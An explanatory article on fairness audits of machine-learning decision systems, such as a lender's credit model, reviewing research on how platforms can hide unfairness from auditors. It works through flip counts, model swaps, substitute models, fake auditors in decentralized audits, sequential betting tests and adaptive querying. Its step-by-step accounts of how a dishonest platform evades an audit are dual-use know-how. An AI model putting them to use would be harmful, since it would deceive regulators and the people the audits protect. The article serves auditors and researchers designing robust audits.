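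Engineers who want to make a model fairer face almost the same problem, because they look for decisions that satisfy a fairness condition while staying as close as possible to accurate ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used four standard repair methods to cheat. Threshold Manipulation gives each group its own cut-off score. ROC Mitigation changes only decisions near the cut-off, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. Optimal Label Transport shifts the two groups' scores towards a common distribution while moving them as little as possible. Linear Relaxation trains the model under a simplified version of the fairness condition.

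An honest lender would apply one of these methods to all its customers and accept the cost of making some loans it would rather refuse, whereas a dishonest lender applies it only to the audit file. So an auditor who learns that a platform has fairness-repair software still has to find out whether the platform uses it in decisions about all its customers.

What counts as a small change depends on how the auditor looks for manipulation. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studied platforms that submit a sample of their own data to a supervisory authority, which holds the full dataset and checks whether the sample is representative. Some of the manipulation methods it studied altered people's characteristics as little as possible. Statistical tests easily detected this because the altered records didn't match anyone in the original data. Methods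 that mostly selected a different mix of real records were harder to detect.

### How much unfairness a platform can hide

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the four repair methods against an auditor who has a private dataset labelled with the correct answers. The auditor counts how often the platform's answers disagree with the labels and suspects manipulation if the count is too high.

One of the tasks, ACSEmployment, uses US census data to predict whether people in Minnesota aged 16 to 90 had a job in 2018. The audit compared people recorded as "white alone" with everyone else. The platform used either logistic regression or gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct earlier errors. The other data came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A small neural network called LeNet predicted attributes such as smiling, and the audit compared men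 with women.

Concealable unfairness, the difference between the honest model's parity gap and the one the platform reports, ranged from 10 to 20 percentage points depending on the data and the model. Nearly all the methods could hide the honest model's entire gap, but this added some disagreements with the auditor's labels.

The researchers then capped those disagreements at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for the same task. They varied the audit budget from 100 to 5,000 queries. As the budget grew, the amount a platform could hide fell to zero for the "Smiling" task but stayed above zero for the other CelebA attribute they show and for both employment models. Linear Relaxation and ROC Mitigation let a platform hide the most.

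Smiles are easy to recognise, so competent models all make similarly few mistakes and the auditor can set a tight limit. On harder tasks, a platform can hide its flips among the errors an honest model would make. Suppose the lender's honest answers disagree with the auditor's labels 14% of the time, and the auditor allows 20% because some competent lenders disagree that often. In a file of 400, the lender can then add 24 disagreements without exceeding the limit, and it needs only 20 flips. In a file of 4,000, it can add 240 and needs 200. The larger file lets the auditor estimate the lender's error rate more precisely, but that rate is still within the limit.

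The exact amounts would probably differ for better models. LeNet dates from 1998, and the researchers trained it for only two passes through the data. A modern image model would make fewer mistakes on many of the photo tasks, which would let the auditor set a tighter limit. A better model wouldn't help much with predicting employment, because census records don't contain enough information to determine who has a job. Predicting loan repayment is more like predicting employment than like recognising a smile.

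### Why an auditor with one source can't detect the lie

An auditor without labels is in a worse position. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor whose only source is the platform's audit API can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold.

To see why, compare two lenders. One really approves 60% of group A and 55% of group B, and answers truthfully. The other is the lender from the example, which has changed 20 answers so that its file matches the first lender's. The auditor receives the same 400 answers from both. Any rule it applies will give both lenders the same verdict, so it must either clear the dishonest one or accuse the honest one. Sending four million queries wouldn't help, because the dishonest lender could still give the same answers as the honest one.

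The published proof has two cases. If no set of answers would pass, every platform fails and the audit is pointless. If some set would pass, the platform can find and send it. For the parity gap, such a set always exists, since a lender that approves everyone has a gap of zero. The paper also gives a formula for how many answers a platform must change to blind the auditor. As printed, the formula produces a negative number, but the impossibility result doesn't depend on it.

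The proof assumes that the platform knows the queries, but a platform that receives them one at a time can still answer them all from a second, fairer model. However, it will probably change more answers than necessary, and it may fail the audit by chance, as the honest competitor sometimes does.

The proof also assumes that the platform knows the metric. This is realistic when the law sets the test, because companies have to know what the law requires. An auditor could still keep part of the test secret, perhaps by also comparing age groups or looking only at people who later repaid their loans. A lender that had fixed only the parity gap between groups A and B might then fail. The lender could guard against this by satisfying several likely metrics at once, which would take more flips. Keeping the tolerance secret also helps the auditor a little, because a cautious lender would aim for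 a gap of zero, which takes 30 flips instead of 20. If the lender guesses wrong, the auditor will find unfairness in the answers but still won't have evidence that the lender lied.

The lender also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the applications may not include this. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* includes a rule for guessing gender from the last letter of a French first name, which is right 94.2% of the time. The auditor uses the rule in that paper, but a platform could use it too. If 5.8% of the lender's flips landed in the wrong group, each wrong flip would cancel out a correct one, and the lender would need about 23 flips on average instead of 20. Leaving group labels out of the file is therefore a weak defence when names or other details reveal them.

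The assumption most likely to fail is that the auditor knows nothing else. An auditor may have private labels or a second source of the platform's decisions, and even common sense about which applicants a bank should accept can help. But this knowledge doesn't help if the platform has it too. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove in *Robust ML Auditing* that a platform which knows what the auditor finds plausible can pick answers that are both plausible and fair, whenever such answers exist, so the auditor can't rely on a public dataset. A second source must also be independent, since a platform could act through a colluding auditor, which is the case *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* considers.

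When the auditor has an independent reference, a larger sample can make manipulation harder to hide. In the experiments by Lafargue and colleagues, the supervisory authority ran seven statistical tests, and the platform looked for the fairest sample that passed all of them. On a census dataset about income, the disadvantaged group received favourable predictions at 0.30 times the other group's rate. A platform that submitted 10% of its data could raise this ratio to 0.54 undetected, but one that submitted 20% could reach only 0.42. On another income dataset, the platform could still raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.84 with the larger sample, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. These figures assume that the platform knew which tests it faced.

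Sometimes the outside evidence is a leak, as with Meta's Ad Library. Regulators who saw only the search results couldn't have known why they were finding fewer scams. Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports that internal documents showed Meta had worked to make scam ads "not findable".

### If the platform can't change individual answers

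All the flip counts so far assume that the platform can override its model for a single applicant. Godinot and colleagues rule this out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, where every answer has to come from the model. A lender with a simple model might then be unable to approve exactly the 20 people it wants to, because changing the model to approve them would also approve others with similar applications. The minimum-flip formula would still hold as a lower bound, but the lender might have to change more answers. A programmer can get round the restriction by adding a short list of applicants for the system to check before it runs the model, so an auditor who relies on the restriction needs a way to enforce it.

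Even if the auditor can enforce it, the batch tells the lender which answers it must preserve if it swaps its model after the audit. Without that knowledge, it would have to preserve its answers to everyone who might have been the auditor. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness such a swap can bring back. They count the people whose decisions the platform could change to widen the gap, namely those it refused in the favoured group and those it approved in the other group. If there are N such people and the auditor has B queries, the platform can still change at least N − B of the decisions. The gap can therefore grow by at least

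(N − B) / s_max

where s_max is the number of people in the larger group.

Suppose the lender has 4,000 applicants, 2,000 from each group, and approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. It refuses 800 people in group A and approves 900 in group B, so N is 1,700. After an audit with 400 queries, the gap can grow by (1,700 − 400) / 2,000 = 0.65, from 0.15 to 0.80.

That is the best the auditor can do, and it requires using all 400 queries on those 1,700 people. Such an audit set would be useless for measuring the gap, because the lender would appear to refuse everyone in group A and approve everyone in group B. If the auditor instead picked 400 applicants at random, only about 170 would be among the 1,700, and the gap could reach about 0.92. Verma and colleagues also analyse auditors who must keep their estimate of the gap accurate, and find that this requirement gives the platform more freedom.

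These bounds assume a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the bound, and larger audit sets reduced the growth without eliminating it. The calculation also assumes that the platform wants the widest possible gap. A real lender wants profit, so it has little reason to refuse creditworthy people in group B or to approve people in group A who won't repay.

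## Sending queries one at a time: what it protects against and when to stop

An auditor who worries about what the lender can do with a batch could instead shuffle the same 400 applications and submit one from each group every day for 200 days. The auditor doesn't change the queries in response to earlier answers, so any protection must come from the slower delivery.

### What a slow list costs a dishonest lender

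The flip counts below are illustrative calculations, not published results. They assume that the lender has recognised the auditor's account, that honest answers would give the usual approval rates of 60% and 45%, and that the lender must finish with a gap of at most 0.05.

If the lender knows how long the list is, it can answer honestly for months and correct the total near the end. It needs about 20 flips, as in a batch, and can wait until only about 35 applicants remain. Honest answers for those applicants would include about ten approvals in group A and ten refusals in group B, and the lender can get the flips it needs by reversing all of these.

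Slow delivery stops the lender from picking the 20 most borderline applicants in the whole file. Late corrections also show up in the results. Because the auditor shuffled the list, the gap should be about the same in both halves of the audit. If the lender makes all 20 flips in the second half, the gap drops from about 0.15 in the first half to about −0.05 in the second, a change of roughly two standard errors. If it makes them all among the last 35 applicants, it refuses everyone there from group A and approves everyone from group B, a pattern any auditor should notice.

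A careful lender avoids this trend by lying at a steady rate. It knows from its ordinary business that its gap is about 0.15, so from the first day it can approve about 18% of the group B applicants it would otherwise refuse. Near the end it adjusts for chance variation, and it still flips about 20 decisions in total.

An unannounced end makes this harder, because the lender has to keep the running gap within the tolerance all the time. If the auditor won't stop before the fiftieth pair, the lender needs only about three extra flips, because it can watch the count and react. That is fewer than chance variation might suggest, since the difference between the two groups' honest approval counts has a standard deviation of about 10 over 200 pairs. The lender needs about 11 extra flips only if the audit could end after any pair. With fewer than 20 pairs, a lead of one approval exceeds the tolerance,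 so the lender would have to match the groups exactly. But no sensible auditor would stop that early, since an honest lender would often fail too.

The order of the queries doesn't matter if the lender uses a fair substitute model to answer the auditor's account. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the example of a social network that switches to a more lenient moderation model during an audit and back afterwards. A substitute that approves 60% of both groups changes about 30 of the 400 answers. The lender doesn't have to keep a running count, but it then has the same 30% risk of failing by chance as the honest competitor.

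| What the lender knows when it answers | Average flips |
|---|---|
| All 400 applications | 20 |
| Earlier applications and the length of the list | 20 |
| Earlier applications; the audit could end any time after 50 pairs | 23 |
| Earlier applications; the audit could end after any pair | 31 |
| Only that the account belongs to the auditor; it uses a fair substitute | 30, with a 30% risk of failing |

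An auditor gains very little by sending a fixed list of queries slowly through a recognised account. Keeping the end of the audit secret takes no extra effort and is worth doing, but in the realistic case it only raises the number of flips needed to cheat from 20 to 23.

The auditor gains much more if the lender can't tell most of the test applications from real ones. Even then, recognising about 35 of them, or 9% of the list, gives the lender enough answers to flip, wherever they fall in the order. However, it would have to give the unfair-looking answer to nearly all of those 35 without seeing the auditor's running total. If it recognises only 5%, flipping those answers can't close the gap. Slow delivery helps because 400 test applicants are easier to hide among a year's customers than an afternoon's.

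### Spreading the queries over many people

An auditor can blend in with ordinary users by having many people each send a few queries from their own accounts. The lender then has to work out which accounts belong together before it can count the auditor's queries.

Auditors who share the work must decide how much to coordinate. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) studies auditors who test the same model for different protected attributes, such as gender and marital status. They can work alone, share their answers afterwards, or share their answers and also agree beforehand on which queries to send. With two auditors, both forms of collaboration reduced the average error in the parity gap by 17.4% to 24.6%. Doubling a random sample would reduce the error by about 29%, so the larger pool of answers can account for the whole gain.

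When auditors agree on their queries beforehand, adding more auditors can increase the error. In the version that de Vos and colleagues tested most closely, the auditors divide the population into every combination of their attributes and split their queries equally among the combinations. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 combinations. If each of five auditors has 500 queries, each combination gets about 78, whether it contains a fifth of the population or hardly anyone, so the auditors learn too little about the largest combinations. On a US census dataset, the error had begun to rise again with five auditors, whereas it kept falling for auditors who only shared answers afterwards.

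The platform in that study answers honestly, so the results are about accuracy, not cheating. They still matter to auditors who want to stay hidden. If sharing answers afterwards works at least as well as planning queries together, auditors can avoid a common plan, which might give their queries a recognisable pattern.

Splitting an audit among many people also lets dishonest people join. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, fake auditors can easily invent results because participants, to protect the people in their data, share only four counts: how many queries they sent about each of two groups, and how many favourable decisions each group received. In a single exchange of counts, two fake auditors among 20 honest ones moved the estimated gap between the groups from −0.23 into the passing range of ±0.05.

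The usual remedy for bad contributions is to ignore outliers, for instance by taking a median. This works poorly if the honest auditors see very different populations, because an honest hospital with unusual patients can look the same as a dishonest one. When the researchers divided the data very unevenly, the middle 90% of the honest auditors' individual estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and many of these auditors got the direction of the gap wrong.

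The paper's defence avoids this problem by checking, in every round, whether a participant's new counts fit their own earlier mix of groups and earlier approval rate in each group. It measures the three deviations in standard deviations, takes the largest as a suspicion score S, and gives the new counts a weight of

1 / (1 + S)²

In tests, 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 fake ones audited a language model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The fakes got an unfair model passed in 97% of audits without a defence, 24% with a median, 41% with a trimmed mean and 3% with the new method. The new method failed only on a model with a gap of 0.063, barely above the tolerance.

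That 3% is probably too optimistic, because the simulated fakes change their reported rates every round to cancel out the honest counts, which is what the method detects. A fake could instead invent a set of approval rates at the start and stick to them. It would then be unable to adjust, as the paper notes, but it works with the platform, which already knows its own gap and can choose suitable rates in advance. The formula would even give this fake more weight than an honest auditor. An honest auditor's largest deviation is typically a bit more than one standard deviation, which gives a weight of about 0.2, whereas someone who reports nearly identical rates every time gets a weight close to 1.

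The study also assumes the platform can't distinguish participants' queries from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't test whether spreading the queries hides them. It requires an approved list of participants, because otherwise one liar could join under many names. A regulator who recruits volunteers would need to check their identities and, ideally, ask for a random sample of the raw answers.

### How many queries to plan for

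Sending queries over time helps protect against cheating, and it may also let the auditor stop early. In a batch, the auditor has to choose the sample size before seeing any answers.

If the auditor wants to estimate the lender's gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, each group needs

1.96² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 750 applicants

An auditor who only wants to know whether the gap exceeds the tolerance can make do with fewer. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total:

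n = ((z₁ + z₂) × (σ_A + σ_B) / (gap − tolerance))²

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of a single decision in each group, about 0.49 and 0.50 for the lender. z₁ controls the risk of failing a platform that is within the tolerance, and z₂ controls the chance of catching one that isn't. With the common choices of 5% and 80%, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, and the lender audit needs about 765 applicants in total. This is more than necessary, because 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test and the question is one-sided. With the one-sided cut-off, about 600 would be enough.

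By the same standard, the original audit of 400 applicants has only about a 50% chance of proving that the lender exceeds the tolerance. The lender fails under a rule that uses only the measured gap of 0.15, but it could contest that result by citing the margin of error.

The formula assumes that the auditor samples the two groups in proportion to σ_A and σ_B, which for this lender means almost equal numbers. Other measures require more samples. In Singh and colleagues' example using census data, comparing the groups' true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing their rates of favourable decisions.

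The auditor's main difficulty is having to guess the gap in advance. If the true gap is 0.10 instead of 0.15, the number of queries required rises from about 765 to about 3,100. If it is 0.30, most of the 765 queries are unnecessary. An auditor who sends queries over time could avoid this guess by watching the results and stopping when they are clear, but an ordinary significance test isn't valid when used that way.

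### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the auditor runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the auditor repeats the test as answers arrive and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises above 5%, because each repeat is another opportunity for one.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured how often repeated checking causes false alarms in simulated surveys where people chose between invented political candidates. The candidates' characteristics had no effect on the choices, so every significant result was a false alarm. When the researchers ran a 5% test after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, about 35% of 1,000 simulated surveys produced a false alarm. With a test designed for repeated checking, the rate stayed below 5%. An auditor who recalculates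 the gap after every ten applicants has the same problem with false alarms.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015), which adapted sequential tests to experiments on websites, calls repeated significance testing a "particularly pernicious" form of p-value hacking. A simple remedy is to divide the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm among the checks, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%, but each check requires stronger evidence than the one before, so the audit takes longer.

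### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that an auditor can check after every answer. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on the lender's answers. The bets are fair if the lender treats the groups equally, so a large profit is evidence of unequal treatment.

Before each pair of applicants, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½, using only the earlier answers. The lender then decides about one applicant from each group. Let Y_A and Y_B be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The auditor's wealth changes by the factor

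1 + λ × (Y_A − Y_B)

With a stake of 0.2, the auditor gains 20% if the lender approves only the applicant from group A, loses 20% if it approves only the one from group B, and otherwise breaks even. If the lender has no gap, gains and losses are equally likely and the auditor can't expect to profit, whatever the stakes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth in such a game ever reaches 1/α times its starting value is at most α. For α = 5%, the auditor therefore fails the lender if the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value. The chance of wrongly failing a lender with no gap is then at most 5% over the entire audit, however many times the auditor checks the wealth.

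The auditor doesn't need to know the gap in advance. The stake starts at zero, and a standard learning rule called Online Newton Step raises or lowers it based on which bets would have won so far. A bad choice of stakes makes the test slower but doesn't cause more false alarms.

To allow a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor subtracts it from the difference:

1 + λ × (Y_A − Y_B − 0.05)

The auditor also makes a separate series of bets with the groups reversed, in case group B is the favoured one. Since this creates two chances of a false alarm, each series has to reach 40 instead of 20.

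The tolerance version needs a correction. The proof works only if the stake is never negative, but the published rule allows stakes down to −½. With a negative stake, the auditor could profit when a lender's gap is well within the tolerance, and would eventually fail that lender. Limiting the stake to between 0 and ½ fixes this.

In the lender example, a stake of about 0.2 is close to the best. In an average hundred pairs, the lender approves only the applicant from group A in 33, only the one from group B in 18, and both or neither in 49. Each pair of the first kind multiplies the auditor's wealth by 1.19, each of the second by 0.79 and each tie by 0.99, so wealth grows by a factor of about 2.7 over the hundred pairs. At that rate it reaches 40 after about 370 pairs, or 740 applicants. That is only slightly fewer than the 765 from the formula of Singh and colleagues, and an auditor who has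 to learn the right stake would need more. But if the lender's approval rates were 60% and 30%, about 60 pairs would be enough.

Chugg and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the expected number of pairs grows at most in proportion to

1 / (gap − tolerance)²

so halving the distance to the tolerance takes about four times as many queries. Fixed-size tests have the same problem. No stopping rule makes borderline cases cheap.

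If the query budget runs out first, the auditor can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 as a last check and fail the lender if the wealth is at least U/α. A final wealth of 10 would give a 50% chance of failing. This is statistically valid, but a regulator would have trouble defending a verdict that depended on a random draw.

The researchers compared betting with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap arises by chance. They used models trained on credit-default and US census data, with gaps of about 0.03 and 0.09. Uncorrected repeated tests sometimes stopped sooner than betting, but only with false-alarm rates of around one half. Tests that divided the 5% false-alarm limit among the checks were usually slower than betting.

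An auditor can also apply the bets to a finished batch by revealing the answers one at a time in random order. The result is valid, but this saves no queries because the auditor has already sent them all.

### How many queries early stopping saves

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) report how many queries their audits used. Their test tracks how much better the answers fit a gap above 0.05 than one below it. The model fails if this measure reaches an upper limit and passes if it reaches a lower one. If it reaches neither within 4,000 queries, the result is inconclusive. They ran each audit 20 times on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.

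| True gap | Average queries | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.172 | 191 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.171 | 215 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.092 | 2,349 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.089 | 2,412 | 70% | 95% |

The remaining 25% and 30% of audits were inconclusive, not wrong. The number of queries needed also varied a lot between audits. For the model that needed 191 queries on average, the standard deviation was 215.

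The saving of about 95% in the top two rows is misleading because detecting a gap of 0.17 doesn't take 4,000 queries. The formula of Singh and colleagues gives at most about 545, and early stopping saves a bit over 60% compared with that. Unlike the betting test, the test by Pitsiorlas and colleagues has no guaranteed error rate. In one experiment with a different fairness measure, it wrongly failed a compliant model in 2 of 20 runs.

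The savings in the conjoint study are smaller because it compares early stopping with sample sizes that researchers actually use. For moderate effects, its test often had at least a 50% chance of stopping early, and the average saving in sample size frequently exceeded 25%. When the true effect was 25% larger than researchers had planned for, the average saving was over 20%. Auditors can probably expect similar savings if they have a reasonable idea of the gap beforehand, and larger ones if they don't.

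### Why passing takes longer than failing

If the betting test hasn't raised an alarm, the auditor can't conclude that the lender is fair. In the lender example, the wealth after 200 pairs would typically be about 7, well short of 40, so the lender would usually avoid an alarm without a single flip. An auditor who treats "no alarm yet" as a pass therefore makes cheating easier than in a plain batch audit, where the lender needed 20 flips.

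To pass the lender, the auditor needs positive evidence that the gap is small, for instance from further bets that pay off when the gap is within the tolerance. Even if the lender approves exactly 60% of both groups, it takes well over 1,000 pairs to show that the gap is below 0.05 in both directions.

The problem is worse when the auditor searches for failures instead of measuring one fixed gap. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor look for any sizeable subgroup on which a model performs badly. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 observations. To pass the model, the auditor has to reject the claim that the search will find a failure within a set number of queries. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until all those queries have been used, no valid test can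 reject this claim with a probability above its false-alarm rate, because the search might still succeed on a later query.

An auditor can also assume that the provider is cheating until the evidence shows otherwise. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) takes this approach with companies that resell access to language models and may deliver less reasoning than the customer bought. The auditor sends requests in pairs, one at the paid level and one as a control, and bets that the paid answer will be better. If the reseller cheats, neither answer is more likely to win, so the auditor's wealth doesn't grow on average. The reseller passes only if its paid answers are noticeably better than the controls. The auditor divides the money among many possible stakes instead of trying to learn the best one.

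These tests also make it easier to keep the end of an audit secret. The betting guarantee holds at every moment, so the auditor can pick the final day at random without increasing the risk of a false alarm. But a lender that recognises every query and knows the betting rule can calculate the auditor's wealth, and it needs to lie only when that wealth gets close to 40. The auditor should therefore keep both the stakes and the end date private, and require positive evidence before declaring a pass.

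## Choosing each query from earlier answers: how much it saves and when it saves nothing

Suppose the lender gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1,024 and approves everyone who scores above a cutoff. The auditor knows how the lender calculates the score but not where the cutoff is, and wants to find it to within one point. An adaptive auditor starts with an applicant who scores 512. If the lender refuses, the cutoff is at least 512, so the auditor tries 768 next. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

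In a batch, the auditor has to send one applicant at every whole-number score from 1 to 1,023. If it leaves out 600, it can't tell a cutoff just below 600 from one just above. A batch therefore takes 1,023 queries, compared with 10 for adaptive querying.

The difference is so large because an auditor can only submit applicants, and each decision shows only whether the cutoff is above or below one score. If the auditor could ask any yes-or-no question about the cutoff, ten questions in a batch would be enough, because it could number the 1,024 possible intervals in binary and ask for each digit of the correct interval's number.

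The difference also shrinks when the auditor needs less precision. Suppose the auditor knows how scores are distributed in each group and wants to estimate the parity gap to within 0.05. It can mark the nine scores that divide each group into tenths, 18 in all. At most a tenth of either group lies between neighbouring marks, so moving the cutoff within that interval changes the gap by at most 0.10, and the midpoint of the possible gaps is within 0.05 of the truth. A batch needs 18 queries to find the interval that contains the cutoff, and an adaptive search needs at most five. A random sample that ignores the scores needs about 1,500. Nearly all of the saving from 1,500 queries to five comes from knowing how the model works, which a batch auditor can use too.

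### The models that still fit the answers

Yan and Zhang apply the same idea to any class of models that the auditor knows. After each answer, the auditor discards every model in the class that would have answered differently, then computes the parity diameter, which is the difference between the largest and smallest parity gaps among the remaining models. If those gaps run from 0.11 to 0.19, the diameter is 0.08, and an auditor who reports the midpoint, 0.15, is wrong by at most 0.04.

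A small diameter also limits how much the gap can change if the lender swaps models after the audit. The new model must be one of the survivors, so its gap is between 0.11 and 0.19 too. To estimate the gap to within ε both now and after any swap, the auditor keeps querying until the diameter is at most 2ε.

The best next query is the one that leaves the least work in the worst case. Yan and Zhang define the cost of a set V of surviving models recursively:

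Cost(V) = 0, if the parity diameter of V is at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y to query x), otherwise

This describes a game in which the auditor picks an applicant x and an opponent picks whichever answer y prolongs the audit most, as long as at least one model in the class fits all the answers. An auditor who always picks the minimising query finishes within Cost(H) queries, where H is the whole class. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic auditor can guarantee to finish in fewer.

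For cutoffs, the best query roughly halves the range of possible values, but for most classes of models the minimum number of queries needed is impractical to calculate. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can approximate that number to within a factor of 0.3 × ln|H|, where |H| is the number of models in the class. For a million models, that factor is about four.

Yan and Zhang therefore also give a practical algorithm. A learning algorithm proposes a model that fits the answers so far. The auditor then builds a test set that guarantees a parity diameter of at most 2ε if the lender's answers all match the proposed model's. The audit ends if they do. Otherwise, the learner has made a mistake and proposes another model. A learner that starts with 1,024 candidate models and always takes a majority vote of those that still fit the answers makes at most ten mistakes.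 The auditor can send each test set as a batch, so this method needs only a few rounds.

The guarantee for the practical algorithm is loose. With 1,024 models, 4,000 possible applicants and a 5% chance of failure, it allows about a thousand times the optimal number of queries, before counting an unspecified constant. Yan and Zhang found that the algorithm still achieved smaller diameters than random sampling with the same number of queries, but they tested only linear models on small datasets.

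### How much a linear model saves

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves if the total is high enough. If the lender uses one with d features, the auditor can learn the weights instead of just counting approvals. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of a well-behaved population, adaptive learning takes on the order of d × log(1/ε) queries. Fitting a linear model to a random batch takes roughly d/ε queries, by standard learning theory.

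The table leaves out constants, so its entries are useful only for comparison.

| Features | Allowed error | Random batch, count approvals (1/ε²) | Random batch, fit a model (d/ε) | Adaptive learning (d × log₂(1/ε)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 400 | 200 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 66 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 400 | 2,000 | 432 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 664 |

Adaptive learning is most useful when the lender uses few features and the auditor needs a precise answer. With 100 features and an allowed error of 0.05, counting approvals in a random batch works just as well, and the auditor doesn't have to know anything about the model.

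However, counting approvals doesn't protect against a swap. In Yan and Zhang's example of a lender that can fit any pattern of decisions, a random half of group A gives an accurate estimate, but the lender can then move the gap by up to 1/2 by changing its decisions for the other half. Fitting a linear model to a large enough random batch does protect against a swap, because all the linear models that match the batch are nearly the same.

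An auditor who adapts its queries by a predictable rule can do worse than one who sends a random batch. Suppose the lender can fit any pattern of decisions on n people in group A, and the auditor wants an estimate to within 0.25. A small random sample is enough, however large n is. But if the auditor follows a fixed rule and the lender refuses every applicant it sends, anyone who knows the rule can work out every query in advance. A model that refuses exactly those applicants and approves everyone else then gives the auditor the same answers as a model that refuses everyone. The auditor has to query at least half the group to get an estimate to within 0.25, so an adaptive auditor should choose some of its queries at random.

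Yan and Zhang also give an adaptive algorithm for linear classifiers when each group follows a normal distribution. The share of a group that the lender approves depends only on how many standard deviations the group's average member is from the decision boundary, and on which side. The auditor submits the average member, then changes one feature at a time until the decision flips, finding each crossing point by repeated halving. These points determine the distance. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes d queries, and any algorithm needs at least the smaller of d and 1/ε².

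This wouldn't work well on a real lender. For ten features and an error of 0.05, the published formulas give about 210 queries for each group, and some of the test applicants are more than 6,000 standard deviations from the average. Application forms would reject such values, and a platform looking for auditors would almost certainly notice them.

Without such assumptions about the population, the saving can disappear even if nobody plans a swap. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of applicants for whom the class can produce every pattern of decisions. Yan and Zhang prove that if this number is much larger than 1/ε², then on some populations every auditor, adaptive or not, needs on the order of 1/ε² queries.

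*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) studies an adaptive auditor who doesn't know the model class. The auditor writes the model as a weighted sum of simple functions and uses queries to find the large weights. Estimating how often a small change to an input changes the decision takes on the order of 1/ε queries. Estimating the parity gap takes on the order of 1/ε², the same rate as random sampling.

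### When the model can fit any answers

Godinot and colleagues prove that adaptive querying gives no extra protection against swaps if the platform's models can fit any pattern of decisions. The parity diameter after the audit is then

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

whatever the answers were and however the auditor chose the queries.

The formula follows from the two most extreme models that fit the record. One approves every unqueried applicant in group A and refuses every unqueried applicant in group B, and the other does the reverse. Suppose the lender has 2,000 applicants in each group, and the auditor queries 200 from each and finds 120 approvals in A and 90 in B. The first model has a gap of 0.06 + 0.90 − 0.045 = 0.915, and the second has a gap of 0.06 − (0.045 + 0.90) = −0.885. The diameter is the difference between these gaps, 1.8 out of a maximum of 2.

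The auditor would have to query 95% of each group, or 3,800 of the 4,000 applicants, to reduce the diameter to 0.10. Adapting doesn't help because the auditor can learn nothing about one applicant's decision from another's. The auditor can do a little better by concentrating on the smaller group, where each query covers a larger share, but it can make that choice before sending any queries. With 3,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, spending all 400 queries on group B gives a diameter of 1.6, compared with 1.8 if the auditor samples both groups at the same rate.

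An auditor who doesn't know the class is in the same position, because it can't rule out any pattern. Adaptive querying can therefore protect against swaps only if the platform discloses what kind of model it uses and the auditor can make sure it keeps using that kind. If the lender uses a simple cutoff but can add a list of 100 people to treat differently, it can change the gap by 0.05 in either direction after the audit, even if the auditor has located the cutoff exactly.

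To study models between these extremes, Godinot and colleagues use what they call a dictionary: a model that stores decisions for up to m people and refuses everyone else. Let m′ be the number of places left after subtracting the approvals that the auditor has found. The parity diameter is

min(unqueried in A, m′) / size of A + min(unqueried in B, m′) / size of B

Suppose the dictionary can hold 500 of the 4,000 applicants and uses every place for an approval. A random audit of 400 applicants finds about 50 of them, which leaves 450 places and a diameter of 0.45. If the auditor happened to query 400 of the approved people, only 100 places would be left, and the diameter would be 0.10. But earlier answers give the auditor almost no help in choosing those people, because finding one person in the dictionary doesn't reveal who else is there.

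Even the best possible audit set does no better than random sampling when the dictionary is large enough. In a simulation with 1,000 people and 100 queries, this happened once the dictionary could store more than 70% of people.

Modern models may be able to match any answers on the audit set and still make sensible decisions elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods can't beat random sampling on these models either. Their published bound for this case is too weak to show this, because it is zero or negative when the auditor queries the same share of both groups. But a direct count supports much of the conclusion. If the lender's model can match any answers on the audit set and separate the other 3,600 applicants by group with 5% errors, the diameter is still at least 1.62.

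### How flexible real models are

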